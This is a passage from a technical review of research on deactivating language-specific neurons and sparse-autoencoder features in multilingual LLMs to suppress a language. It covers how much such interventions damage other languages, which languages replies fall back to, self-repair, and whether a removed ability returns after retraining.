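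Tang and colleagues describe the effect on other languages as negligible when measured by perplexity, but it looks much larger in the writing scores. Zeroing the French neurons reduced the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, close to the 2.01 from zeroing the Spanish neurons. Zeroing the Spanish neurons reduced the French score to 2.57, and zeroing the French neurons reduced it to 2.50, a difference well within the variation from zeroing random neurons. So in this model, LAPE can't suppress French without also damaging Spanish.

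Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they have many written characters in common. Zeroing the Japanese list lowered the Chinese score by 1.09 points, and zeroing the Chinese list lowered the Japanese score by 0.55. In the more recent work on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the Chinese-related neurons also responded to Japanese.

Shared vocabulary or script can't explain everything in the table. When the researchers zeroed the Vietnamese list, Vietnamese lost 0.96 points, but French lost 1.00 and Spanish lost 1.02, though neither is related to Vietnamese. Spanish lost at least 0.44 points whichever list they zeroed, including the Japanese one.

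Some of these losses may be noise, since GPT-4's scores are imprecise and the model's answers were mediocre to begin with. But they are several times larger than the losses from deactivating random neurons. A provider that wanted to suppress Vietnamese would have to expect worse Spanish and French, and would also want to know the effect on English, which the table omits.

### The Everest reply in detail

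Tang and colleagues print one reply from a model with a language's neurons set to zero and nothing else changed. It is the description of Everest in which Traditional Chinese and English replaced Simplified Chinese. Comparing it with the normal reply suggests that the suppression is much weaker than the garbled text makes it look.

The first sentence matches the normal reply's word for word, except that three of its 17 characters (个, 玛 and 顶) appear in their Traditional forms (個, 瑪 and 頂). The other 14 look the same in both scripts. The second sentence repeats the statement in English. The third is in Chinese again, apart from the Latin letters in the mountain's name, and describes the climber as excited and gratified, rather than excited and proud as in the normal reply.

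The model retained Chinese vocabulary and grammar and still answered the question, but it became worse at one way of writing the language.

One explanation is that LAPE mostly finds neurons for a script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, applied the method to the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, it found largely separate sets of neurons for the two versions of Hindi. Across the languages they tested, the overlap was usually below 0.3 on a scale from 0 (no shared neurons) to 1 (identical sets). Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less, so the neurons seem to respond more to the tokens than to grammar.

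Verma and colleagues did not compare Simplified with Traditional Chinese, so it is only a guess that the same thing happened in the Everest reply. If it did, suppressing Chinese would require targeting Simplified, Traditional and romanised Chinese separately, and deactivating each extra list of neurons would further damage other languages.

### Why higher perplexity and lower scores do not amount to a block

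A model's perplexity can rise without changing its output. Suppose a model gives the correct French token a probability of 0.90 each time, and zeroing some neurons lowers this to 0.60. Perplexity on French rises by half, from 1.11 to 1.67. But the correct token is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same French as before.

Perplexity also doesn't measure which language a model replies in. Researchers compute it on existing text, so when they test French, the model only has to continue text that is already in French. In a conversation, the first few tokens of a reply largely determine its language, but they hardly affect an average over a million tokens. A model could start answering French questions in English, as newer models often do when their French neurons are deactivated, without much change in its perplexity on French.

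Perplexity was misleading in one of Verma and colleagues' tests. They took neurons specific to Hindi in its native script and replaced their activations with the averages for English. The model started to write fluent English, but its perplexity fell to 0.31 of the normal level, which would usually mean that it had become much better at Hindi.

Another weakness of GPT-4's quality scores is that they barely reflect the language of an answer. Before any intervention, Llama 2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 per cent of the time. It still scored 4.16 on them, compared with 3.51 on Spanish questions, which it answered in Spanish 81 per cent of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the activity of the Indonesian neurons, the share of answers in Indonesian rose to 99 per cent, but the score rose only to 4.28.

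Zeroing the Indonesian neurons lowers the score from 4.16 to 2.84, which shows that the answers got worse but not whether they are still in Indonesian. A provider that wants to stop Indonesian output would need to know how many replies are still in Indonesian and how many of those an Indonesian speaker could understand. Tang and colleagues measured the language of replies before any intervention and after strengthening the neurons, but they give no such figure for zeroing them.

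Even if all the remaining answers were in Indonesian, a score of 2.84 would indicate poor answers rather than missing ones. The undamaged model scored 2.86 in Japanese, so a score this low does not show that a language has been blocked.

### A retest that found almost no damage

The drop in quality may also depend on the size of the model. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, repeated the LAPE procedure on Llama 2 7B. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 0.347 to 0.341. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons lowered it more, to 0.317. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons slightly raised the score on Vietnamese reading comprehension, from 0.372 to 0.383.

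Multiple-choice tests require almost no writing, so they could miss damage to the neurons near the end of the model. However, the open-ended answers did not get worse either. Their scores, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 2.37 to 2.67 in Chinese and from 1.93 to 2.26 in Vietnamese.

Le and Li also zeroed each language's own neurons in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and the scores hardly changed. Chinese went from 6.83 to 6.73, and Vietnamese from 7.01 to 7.30. These scores had plenty of room to fall, whereas the weaker model's scores had little.

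These results don't directly contradict the original writing scores, which came from a model ten times as large. The Chinese list for the 70B model has 5,153 neurons, while Tang and colleagues' list for the 7B model has fewer than 600. Zeroing so few neurons may not be enough to disrupt the smaller model's Chinese, but the perplexity tests showed a clear effect at 7B. If Le and Li reproduced the lists faithfully, zeroing these neurons makes the smaller model predict a language less well without making its answers in that language noticeably worse.

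### Other ways of choosing the neurons

LAPE measures how often a neuron is active, which may not match how much the model depends on it. Le and Li tried to measure dependence more directly by tracing the model's predictions backwards through its layers and estimating how much each neuron had contributed. They then looked for neurons whose contributions to one language were unusually concentrated in a few examples.

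Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons found this way cut the 7B base model's Vietnamese reading comprehension score from 0.372 to 0.223. It also considerably damaged languages a provider would want to keep, cutting the English exam score from 0.458 to 0.352 and the Chinese one from 0.347 to 0.282. Zeroing the Chinese neurons had a weaker effect on the language it targeted, lowering the Chinese exam score by only 0.016.

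Zhao and colleagues had earlier measured importance by removal. They calculated how far a layer's output would move if one neuron were missing:

importance = ‖layer output without the neuron − layer output with it‖

The researchers selected the neurons whose importance was above a set level for every document they tried in a language. These made up about 0.13 per cent of the neurons in Vicuna 7B, and zeroing them reduced its summary scores almost to nothing. The Chinese score fell from 61.1 to 0.00. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons made no difference. The average score for Mistral 7B, from another developer, fell from 25.8 to 0.21.

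These are the most dramatic figures in the early work, but they don't show that the model no longer wrote usable text in any language. The score compares a summary's wording with a reference summary in the article's language, so a perfect English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful content, which is stronger evidence of a breakdown than the score.

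Another problem is that their rule selects any neuron that matters for every Spanish document, even if it matters just as much for English. When they zeroed only the Spanish-selected neurons in Vicuna's middle layers, reading comprehension fell by 27.1 points in Spanish and by 28.0 in English, from 57.5 to 29.5. In the early layers, the damage was much more specific to Spanish, with a loss of 3.2 points in Spanish and 1.4 in English. Zeroing all the selected neurons at once may therefore have broken English too, but the summary test that produced the near-zero scores did not include English.

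In a third study, *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) used 500 texts in each of six languages to rank neurons by how well their average output separated one language from the other five. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the strongest positive link to it and the 1,000 with the strongest negative link. As in Llama 2 70B, most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers.

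In XGLM, a small multilingual model, any two languages shared less than 5 per cent of these neurons. That is far below the quarter that Chinese and Japanese shared under LAPE, but the selection method probably accounts for much of the difference. A neuron that responds to both Chinese and Japanese is a poor detector of either one, so it ranks lower.

Kojima and colleagues fixed each neuron at its typical value for the chosen language, rather than zeroing it, to make the model write that language. When Llama 2 7B wrote without a prompt, the share of text in the chosen language averaged 14.5 per cent before the intervention. It rose to 15.3 per cent when they fixed only the positively linked neurons, 20.5 per cent when they fixed only the negatively linked ones, and 35.7 per cent when they fixed both. Much of the control over language in this model therefore seems to come from neurons whose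 output is low for the chosen language, which LAPE is not designed to find.

The intervention worked better when the prompt asked for a translation without naming a language. The share of German translations rose from 0 to 66 per cent, and the share of Chinese ones from 1 to 76 per cent. But when the prompt asked for German by name, forcing the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced the forced language at most 3 per cent of the time. The exception among requests that named a language was Japanese with the Chinese neurons forced, which produced Chinese 96 per cent of the time.

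A user may therefore be able to overcome a change to a few thousand neurons just by naming a language in the prompt. These tests left the German neurons working normally, so getting German out of a model with those neurons set to zero would be harder.

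## Llama 3.1 and later models: the reply comes in another language

The Llama 2 tests measured how badly a model wrote after its neurons for a language were deactivated, but not which language it wrote in. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues studied this with newer models in *Language Arithmetics*. When they deactivated the English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and asked it questions in English, a few of the replies were in Spanish, French or Russian.

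The study covers 21 languages and also tests Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse, a family built for 23 languages. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo were base models, while the Aya models had been further trained to follow instructions.

### Where the neurons are in newer models

The researchers selected neurons with LAPE, using 500 megabytes of text per language. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of these neurons are in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28, and few are in the first half of the model. They are also concentrated in the later layers of the other three models, as they were in BLOOM, so deactivating them probably affects writing more than understanding. The table gives the number of neurons for seven of the languages at a 1 per cent cut-off.

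| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Aya Expanse 8B | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 32 | 55 | 51 |
| French | 269 | 156 | 211 | 280 |
| Spanish | 298 | 154 | 277 | 344 |
| Russian | 394 | 213 | 381 | 355 |
| Chinese | 681 | 346 | 702 | 656 |
| Hindi | 781 | 310 | 459 | 498 |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 1,153 | 1,636 | 1,107 |

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so the English list contains roughly 0.01 per cent of them and the Tibetan list 0.3 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 5 per cent expands the Tibetan list to 5,687 neurons but the English list to only 151.

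Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that languages with non-Latin scripts need more neurons of their own. But a model can have many neurons for a language and still be bad at it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on a four-option Tibetan reading test, the worst result of the 21 languages and not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Tibetan may have many neurons because its text looks very different from everything else in the training data.

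The 21 lists have about 10,000 entries in total, but the 1 per cent cut-off allows only about 4,600 different neurons, so the average neuron is on at least two lists. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, over two thirds of each list. A provider that deactivated the Swedish list would therefore also deactivate most of the Danish one.

### Forcing a reply into a chosen language

The researchers also tried to make the model answer in a language of their choice, a test they call language forcing. They translated six short questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where are you from?", into all 21 languages. For each question, they set the neurons for the question's language to zero and changed every neuron i on the target language's list as follows:

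aᵢ ← aᵢ + bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the neuron's average activation on text in the target language. The prompts did not name that language. An automatic classifier identified the language of each reply. The table compares this additive method with two others in Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without zeroing the neurons for the question's language.

| Method | Replies in the target language, 1% cut-off | 5% cut-off |
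|---|---|---|
| Adding typical activations | 31% | 43% |
| Adding typical activations, with zeroing | 42% | 55% |
| Replacing activations with typical ones | 23% | 33% |
| Replacing activations, with zeroing | 36% | 43% |
| Adding a steering vector | 28% | 37% |
| Adding a steering vector, with zeroing | 41% | 51% |

Zeroing the neurons for the question's language added about 12 percentage points to the additive method's success rate, so those neurons influence which language the model replies in. But even the best setting failed 45 per cent of the time. Forcing worked better for Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German than for languages that probably had less training data.

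A classifier can't measure how good a reply is, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality of the forced replies needs more study. Their examples suggest that forcing might also change the content. When they asked in Russian where the model was from, it replied in German that it came from Germany. When they asked its name in French, it replied in Korean that it was Kim Min-su. They do not print the normal replies to these questions, so the examples are only weak evidence that forcing changes the content.

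### Switching off one language after another

The test most relevant to content control used 70 English questions. The researchers switched off more and more of the major languages in Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the language of the replies.

| Languages switched off | Languages that replaced them |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mostly Russian, some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
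| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| German, Russian and Arabic as well | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some replies were still in English, Spanish or French after the researchers had deactivated the neurons for those languages. Mistral Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of fallback languages.

One possible reason the model switched from French to Russian rather than Spanish is that French and Spanish share neurons, so deactivating the French list also weakens Spanish, while Russian overlaps little with languages in Latin script.

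Thai and Vietnamese were not among the 21 languages, so the researchers had no lists of neurons for them. To rule out every fallback language, a provider would need a list for each language the model can write, including languages the provider has never tested.

Setting the neurons to zero, the usual way to switch them off, did not produce these results. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and to −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, where values from 0 to −2 were not enough.

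Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution to the model's running sum, while setting it to −1 reverses the contribution it usually makes. The activation function in these models never returns less than about −0.28. If the researchers fixed the value directly after this function, where LAPE measures it, no text could have produced −1 or −2.5, and the model would have been running in a state it had never encountered in training. The study does not report how well the model still answered.

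The negative setting is also hard to build into an open-weight model. Llama's feed-forward blocks have no constant term that could hold a neuron at −1, so the developer would have to rely on modified software, which has the same weakness as a mask.

### What a fallback language means for content control

Replying in English is enough for a company that only wants to avoid publishing Korean text. It doesn't work if the company wants to withhold the information in the reply, because the user can read the English or have it translated.

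The fallback test does not show how often this would happen, because Gurgurov and colleagues recorded the language of the replies but not whether they were correct. Many probably were correct. Qian and Scherrer, and Tezuka and Inoue, found that the shift towards a particular output language happens mostly in the later layers, so deactivating neurons there would leave most of the processing behind the answer unaffected. Similarly, in the English-only unlearning tests, Qwen2 gave supposedly forgotten facts in Chinese.

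If a provider's output filter works well in Russian but badly in Thai, suppressing Russian could even make matters worse by moving some harmful replies into Thai. The provider could try to reduce this risk by choosing the fallback language itself, for example by activating the English neurons whenever it deactivates the Korean ones, but the forcing results suggest that this would often fail.

Gurgurov and colleagues began with English, which is probably the hardest language to suppress and the one a provider is least likely to block. A model with only Korean deactivated would most likely fall back on English, since unmodified Llama models already slip into it. That would be easier to monitor than a switch to Thai, but it would put the content in the language most users can read.

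### Is the model repairing itself?

Some replies stayed in the language whose neurons had been deactivated. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute these to the model's "strong priors" for English, Spanish and French, but that phrase describes the result more than it explains it.

One possible explanation is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect* while studying how models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the probability of the model's leading answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation in many later layers of different models, but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Self-repair can make an ablated part look less important than it was.

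Gurgurov and colleagues did not test for self-repair, and there seems to be no published test of whether it lets a model keep producing a suppressed language. Such a test would measure how much each remaining part of the model contributes to English words before and after the English neurons are deactivated. Larger contributions afterward would mean the model is compensating, while unchanged contributions would mean those parts were already producing English and the ablation missed them.

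The most closely related evidence suggests that the deactivation missed parts of the model that also carry the language. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), researchers studied a model that answers questions about images and zeroed attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that help set the language of the answer. The effect depended on the language of the question, and for Chinese some other part of the model also carried the language. Zeroing more heads broke the output altogether.

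In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. They studied four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict, while some later neurons worked against it. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition shrank in proportion, which made up for part of the loss. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of those showed this shrinking opposition.

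Their measure of how strongly an intervention changes a neuron also helps to interpret the −1 setting. For a neuron with activation a on one kind of text and b on the contrasting kind, fixing it at v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − b) / (a − b)

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its normal value a, 0 if its value is halfway between a and b, and −1 if it takes the value b. Suppose an English neuron has an activation of 0.5 on English text and −0.1 on French. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −0.67, which is already closer to its French value. If the model still writes English, something other than this neuron must be pushing it towards English. Setting the neuron to −1 gives a dose of −4, far beyond anything French text could produce, which would counteract that push. Ahmad and colleagues confirmed their proportional rule only for doses between −1 and 1, so it can't predict what happens at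 −4.

The simplest explanation for why English persists is that the list of 61 neurons leaves out most of the neurons that matter for English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested the English neurons that LAPE misses. Replacing their activations with the average for other languages raised perplexity on English Wikipedia more than fourfold. Spanish and French must persist for another reason, because their lists are longer and the neurons LAPE finds for them do have an effect.

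### Choosing neurons by their effect

A better selection of neurons might make deactivation more reliable. Le and Li selected neurons in the Llama 2 7B base model by estimated contribution, then zeroed the same neurons in the chat version. GPT-4o scored the chat model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Neurons zeroed | English answers | Vietnamese answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
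| None | 7.99 | 7.01 | 6.83 |
| English | 5.94 | 3.24 | 4.44 |
| Vietnamese | 7.91 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
| Chinese | 7.57 | 6.19 | 6.20 |

The Vietnamese neurons come closest to what a provider would want. Zeroing them lowered the Vietnamese score by 2.07 points and the English score by only 0.08, a far stronger effect than zeroing LAPE's neurons had in the same model. But the Chinese score also fell by 1.32 points, and the remaining Vietnamese score of 4.94 suggests that many of the Vietnamese answers were still usable.

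The other two lists did not isolate their languages. Zeroing the English neurons damaged Vietnamese more than zeroing the Vietnamese neurons did, perhaps because the model relies on English-like processing for every language. Zeroing the Chinese neurons damaged Vietnamese slightly more than Chinese. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect clearly makes deactivation more powerful, but it did not reliably make deactivation more precise in this model.

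### Removing directions instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so zeroing it can damage more than one ability. Several groups have tried to avoid this with sparse autoencoders, which the Qwen Team also used to reduce stray Chinese. Each one learns to rebuild a model's internal vector x from a few directions:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x ≈ W₂f + b₂

The matrices belong to the autoencoder, not the language model. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, called a feature, and each entry of f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training keeps most entries of f at zero. One set of autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features per layer, and at most 32 of them can be active on any token.

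To ablate a feature, researchers subtract the part of x that lies along its direction d, scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − d(d·x)

If x is the model's running sum, this removes everything along d at that layer, whichever neurons put it there, whereas zeroing a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. Later layers can still add the direction back.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of ten languages, they ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more active they were in that language than in the other nine. Ablating the top two features at a given layer worsened the model's predictions of text in that language far more than its predictions of other text.

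In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating both French features together damaged the model's French more than the combined damage from ablating each one alone. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and ablation in those layers noticeably damaged the model's Spanish too.

These features respond to context as well as vocabulary. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the noun activated the Spanish feature more than it did on its own. This is encouraging for suppression, because a method that reacts only to script or individual words could miss much of a language.

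*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found such features using text in only one language. The method took the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences and discarded any that were also consistently active on random sequences of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Ablating the top two in each layer, one layer at a time, made the model substantially worse at predicting text in the target language and had negligible effects on other languages.

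English was the exception, since ablating its features changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is so entangled with general concepts that its contribution is spread over many features. Deng and colleagues had left English out of their main analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages.

The autoencoder may be partly responsible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) note that English made up 74 per cent of the training text for the autoencoders they used with Llama 3.2 1B. An autoencoder trained on so much English may learn many narrow English features instead of one broad one. The team found one feature for conversational English and another for formal or factual writing. Ablating two such features would leave most English text unaffected.

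### Worse predictions, similar answers

Andrylie and colleagues also tested whether suppressing a language's features makes a model worse at a task. They identified 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, out of about two million, and suppressed them by subtracting a fifth of their maximum strength at every token. Perplexity rose mainly in the target language. The task was XWinograd, in which the model chooses between two options for what a word such as "it" refers to, so guessing scores about 0.5.

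| Language suppressed | Its normal score | Its score, all layers changed | Its score, only layers 3–13 changed | English score, all layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Japanese | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Russian | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

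Changing every layer usually lowered the target language's score to near chance, but it did the same to English, which normally scores 0.81. Changing only the middle layers spared English but barely affected most of the target languages. The result closest to selective damage came from changing the middle layers for Portuguese, which lowered the Portuguese score by 0.06 and the English score by 0.02. The French score fell by 0.05 in the same test, but that is probably a loss of only four questions, since every French score is a multiple of 1/83.

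The task only requires the model to choose between two options, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could still write the language. But the results show that an intervention can raise perplexity mainly in the target language and still damage performance in others. A provider that judged the all-layer intervention by perplexity alone could conclude that it had suppressed Japanese with little harm to other languages, even though English performance on this task had fallen almost to chance.

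### A few neurons that break everything

Deactivating a few neurons can also damage a language by breaking the whole model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would make each model collapse. Setting three neurons to zero was enough in Qwen2.5 72B and in a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and seven were enough in Llama 3.3 70B. All three models then scored zero on seven tests, including general knowledge, programming and mathematics in several languages.

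Most of these are single numbers in the output of a feed-forward block, after the model has combined the contributions of all the block's hidden neurons, so they are not neurons in the sense used for LAPE. Hidden neurons were much less critical. Zeroing 1,000 important ones in one of the block's input matrices raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B from 13 to 498, whereas zeroing the four critical outputs raised it to nearly 390,000.

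The collapse was also sudden. Zeroing any three of those four outputs left perplexity at 30 or below. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining ones partly compensate until the last is gone. A provider that kept deactivating more neurons until a language disappeared could therefore see little change for a while and then break the whole model. It would need to test the languages it wants to keep after every addition, because a score of zero in Korean could mean that the model has stopped working in English too.

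### Chat models and prompts that name the language

Nearly all the successful demonstrations used base models or prompts that did not say which language to use. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use, with four instruction-tuned models and prompts that named the language. Following the method of Kojima and colleagues, they fixed 2,000 neurons at values typical of the wanted language, rather than deactivating the unwanted one. They then counted how often the models still replied in another language.

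Xie and colleagues report that replies in the wrong language fell by an average of only 0.83 per cent. A plain average of the 48 results in their table gives a larger drop, about 2.5 percentage points, but most of it comes from one model in one language. In Japanese, the share of wrong-language replies from the multilingual model BLOOMZ fell from 72 to 25 per cent on questions and from 85 to 46 per cent on news summaries. Without those two results, the average drop is 0.8 points.

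The intervention sometimes made models use the wrong language more often. The share of BLOOMZ's Indonesian summaries written in the wrong language rose from 13 to 34 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, the share of wrong-language replies fell from 14 to 7 per cent for Chinese questions but rose from 3 to 8 per cent for Chinese summaries. Llama 3 8B already replied in the right language most of the time, so there was little left to improve.

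The researchers traced many of the failures to the last step of generation, when the model chooses each token. In Japanese summaries by Llama 2 7B, the intervention usually made Japanese tokens more likely, but often not likely enough to overtake the leading token. The researchers always had the model pick the most likely token, so a rise from third place to second did not change the choice. Likewise, suppression that makes a token less likely does not change the choice if that token still ranks first.

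The intervention also changed the content of the models' answers. Xie and colleagues compared answers to Japanese questions before and after it, using a cross-lingual measure of meaning. In Llama 3 8B, the language changed in 16 per cent of the answers, while the match with the reference answer improved in 19 per cent and worsened in 18 per cent. Neurons that influence the language of a reply therefore seem to influence its content too. A provider that deactivated them might change the model's answers without changing their language.

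### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Languages separate most cleanly when the measure is how well a model predicts existing text, but, as with Llama 2, that is a poor guide to what the model would write. The language and correctness of its replies matter more to a provider, and on those measures the effects are weaker, less selective or both.

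There is little evidence that the difference between base and chat models is also a cause. Zeroing Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese reading comprehension by 0.15 in the base version of Llama 2 7B and by 0.12 in the chat version. The score on the English exam fell by 0.11 in the base version and by 0.03 in the chat version. Chat training made this intervention more selective without making it much weaker, although the result covers only one language in one small model.

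The wording of the prompt probably matters more. Gurgurov and colleagues tested forcing with prompts that left the language open, while Kojima and colleagues mostly failed to force a language once the prompt named one. Xie and colleagues also named the language in their prompts and got weak results, but their intervention favored the same language as the prompt, so there was nothing to correct when the model already followed the prompt.

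A provider that suppresses Korean would still have users who explicitly ask for it, and none of these studies tested that case properly. A proper test would deactivate the Korean neurons in a current chat model, explicitly ask for Korean, and record the language of each reply and whether it still contains the answer. It would also include requests for romanised Korean and check that the languages the provider wants to keep still work. Without this test, a provider can expect deactivation to make Korean replies worse or less frequent, but has no good estimate of how often the model would still reply in Korean.

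## Retraining after neurons are removed: the lost ability returns

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a provider that zeroes a language's neurons needs to know whether fine-tuning would bring the language back. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that zeroes language-specific neurons and then fine-tunes the model on that language. But researchers have deleted the neurons behind a different ability and retrained the model, and others have fine-tuned language-specific neurons without deleting any. Based on their results, a deleted language would probably return, but they don't show how much training that would take.

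### Deleting half the neurons in a small model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of whether an ability stays lost after pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained model. They tested the ability to recognise names in news text, not the ability to use a language. The models were small: DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, DistilGPT2 has 82 million, and GPT-2 is listed at 1.5 billion, but the paper's results show 12 layers for GPT-2, which matches the version with about 124 million.

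The researchers fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to label names of people, places, organisations and other things. They then ranked all neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained each model on the same task for eight epochs.

Half is far more than the fraction of a per cent that LAPE selects for a language. The paper's neuron numbering also suggests that its neurons were the 768 numbers in each layer's output vector, rather than the feed-forward hidden units that LAPE selects.

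The table shows F1 scores for all kinds of names. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names it finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
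| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained almost 98 per cent of its lost score in two epochs of retraining. Its score on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names instead, the score on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020, then recovered to 0.947.

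This is good evidence that a model can recover from losing half its neurons, but weaker evidence about removing a single concept, because pruning the place-name neurons left DistilBERT unable to recognise names of any kind.

The random control gives further reason to doubt the selection of neurons. In DistilGPT2, the only model with such a control, pruning random neurons did far more damage than pruning the supposedly critical ones. One likely reason is that random pruning removed more neurons from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the model's first vectors. Damage there affects every later layer. About a seventh of randomly selected neurons come from this layer, compared with only about 1 per cent of the place-name neurons.

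Lo and colleagues interpret the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model also had much more to recover. DistilGPT2 ended up well above its original score when it was retrained after losing its place-name neurons, so it had probably not finished learning the task before the pruning. Eight more epochs would presumably have improved an intact copy too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

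The DistilBERT results also don't show that the ability was only suppressed. The model originally learned the task in three epochs, so regaining most of the ability in two is not obviously faster than learning it for the first time. Settling this would require comparing it with a model that had never learned to label names.

### Where the concept went

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again to see which ones now responded to place names. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the most responsive neurons fell from 22 to 9 per cent, adjusted for how many neurons each layer had left, and the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14 to 20 per cent. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly over the layers.

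DistilGPT2 showed a similar move to earlier layers, with the last layer's share of responsive neurons falling from 26 to 8 per cent. This result is less certain because the table for the random control gives the last layer's share before pruning as only 7 per cent, and the two figures for the unpruned model should be roughly the same.

The concept also seemed to move to neurons that had previously responded to something similar. For each neuron, the researchers measured how close in meaning the five words that activated it most before pruning were to the top five after retraining. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT had originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic",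 two of which were in the original list.

Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed" for relearning, but warn that the relationship is unclear. When they repeated the analysis for people's names, the average similarity between a neuron's old and new words (where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated) was 0.93 in the embedding layer and 0.04 in the last layer. The last layer still responded most strongly to people's names after retraining, so similarity to the old concept can't be the whole explanation.

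If a deleted language returned in the same way, the neurons of related languages would be the obvious candidates to take over. For example, Danish neurons might come to handle Swedish. A provider would have to test the model's Swedish to detect this, because the original Swedish neurons could still be at zero.

### Can training revive a deleted neuron?

Lo and colleagues do not report whether they held the pruned weights at zero during retraining. If they didn't, some of the recovery could have come from the pruned neurons themselves. Whether training can reactivate a pruned neuron depends on which of its weights are zero. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

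Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, set out the three groups of weights that belong to each neuron in a Llama model. Two of them, g and u, read the incoming vector x. The third, v, is the direction that the neuron adds to the output:

a = s(x·g)(x·u)

contribution = a v

Here s is a fixed function called SiLU, with s(0) = 0 and a slope of ½ at zero. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the model's error L would change if that weight changed slightly. If δ is the gradient for the block's output, the chain rule gives

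∂L/∂v = s(x·g)(x·u) δ

∂L/∂u = (δ·v) s(x·g) x

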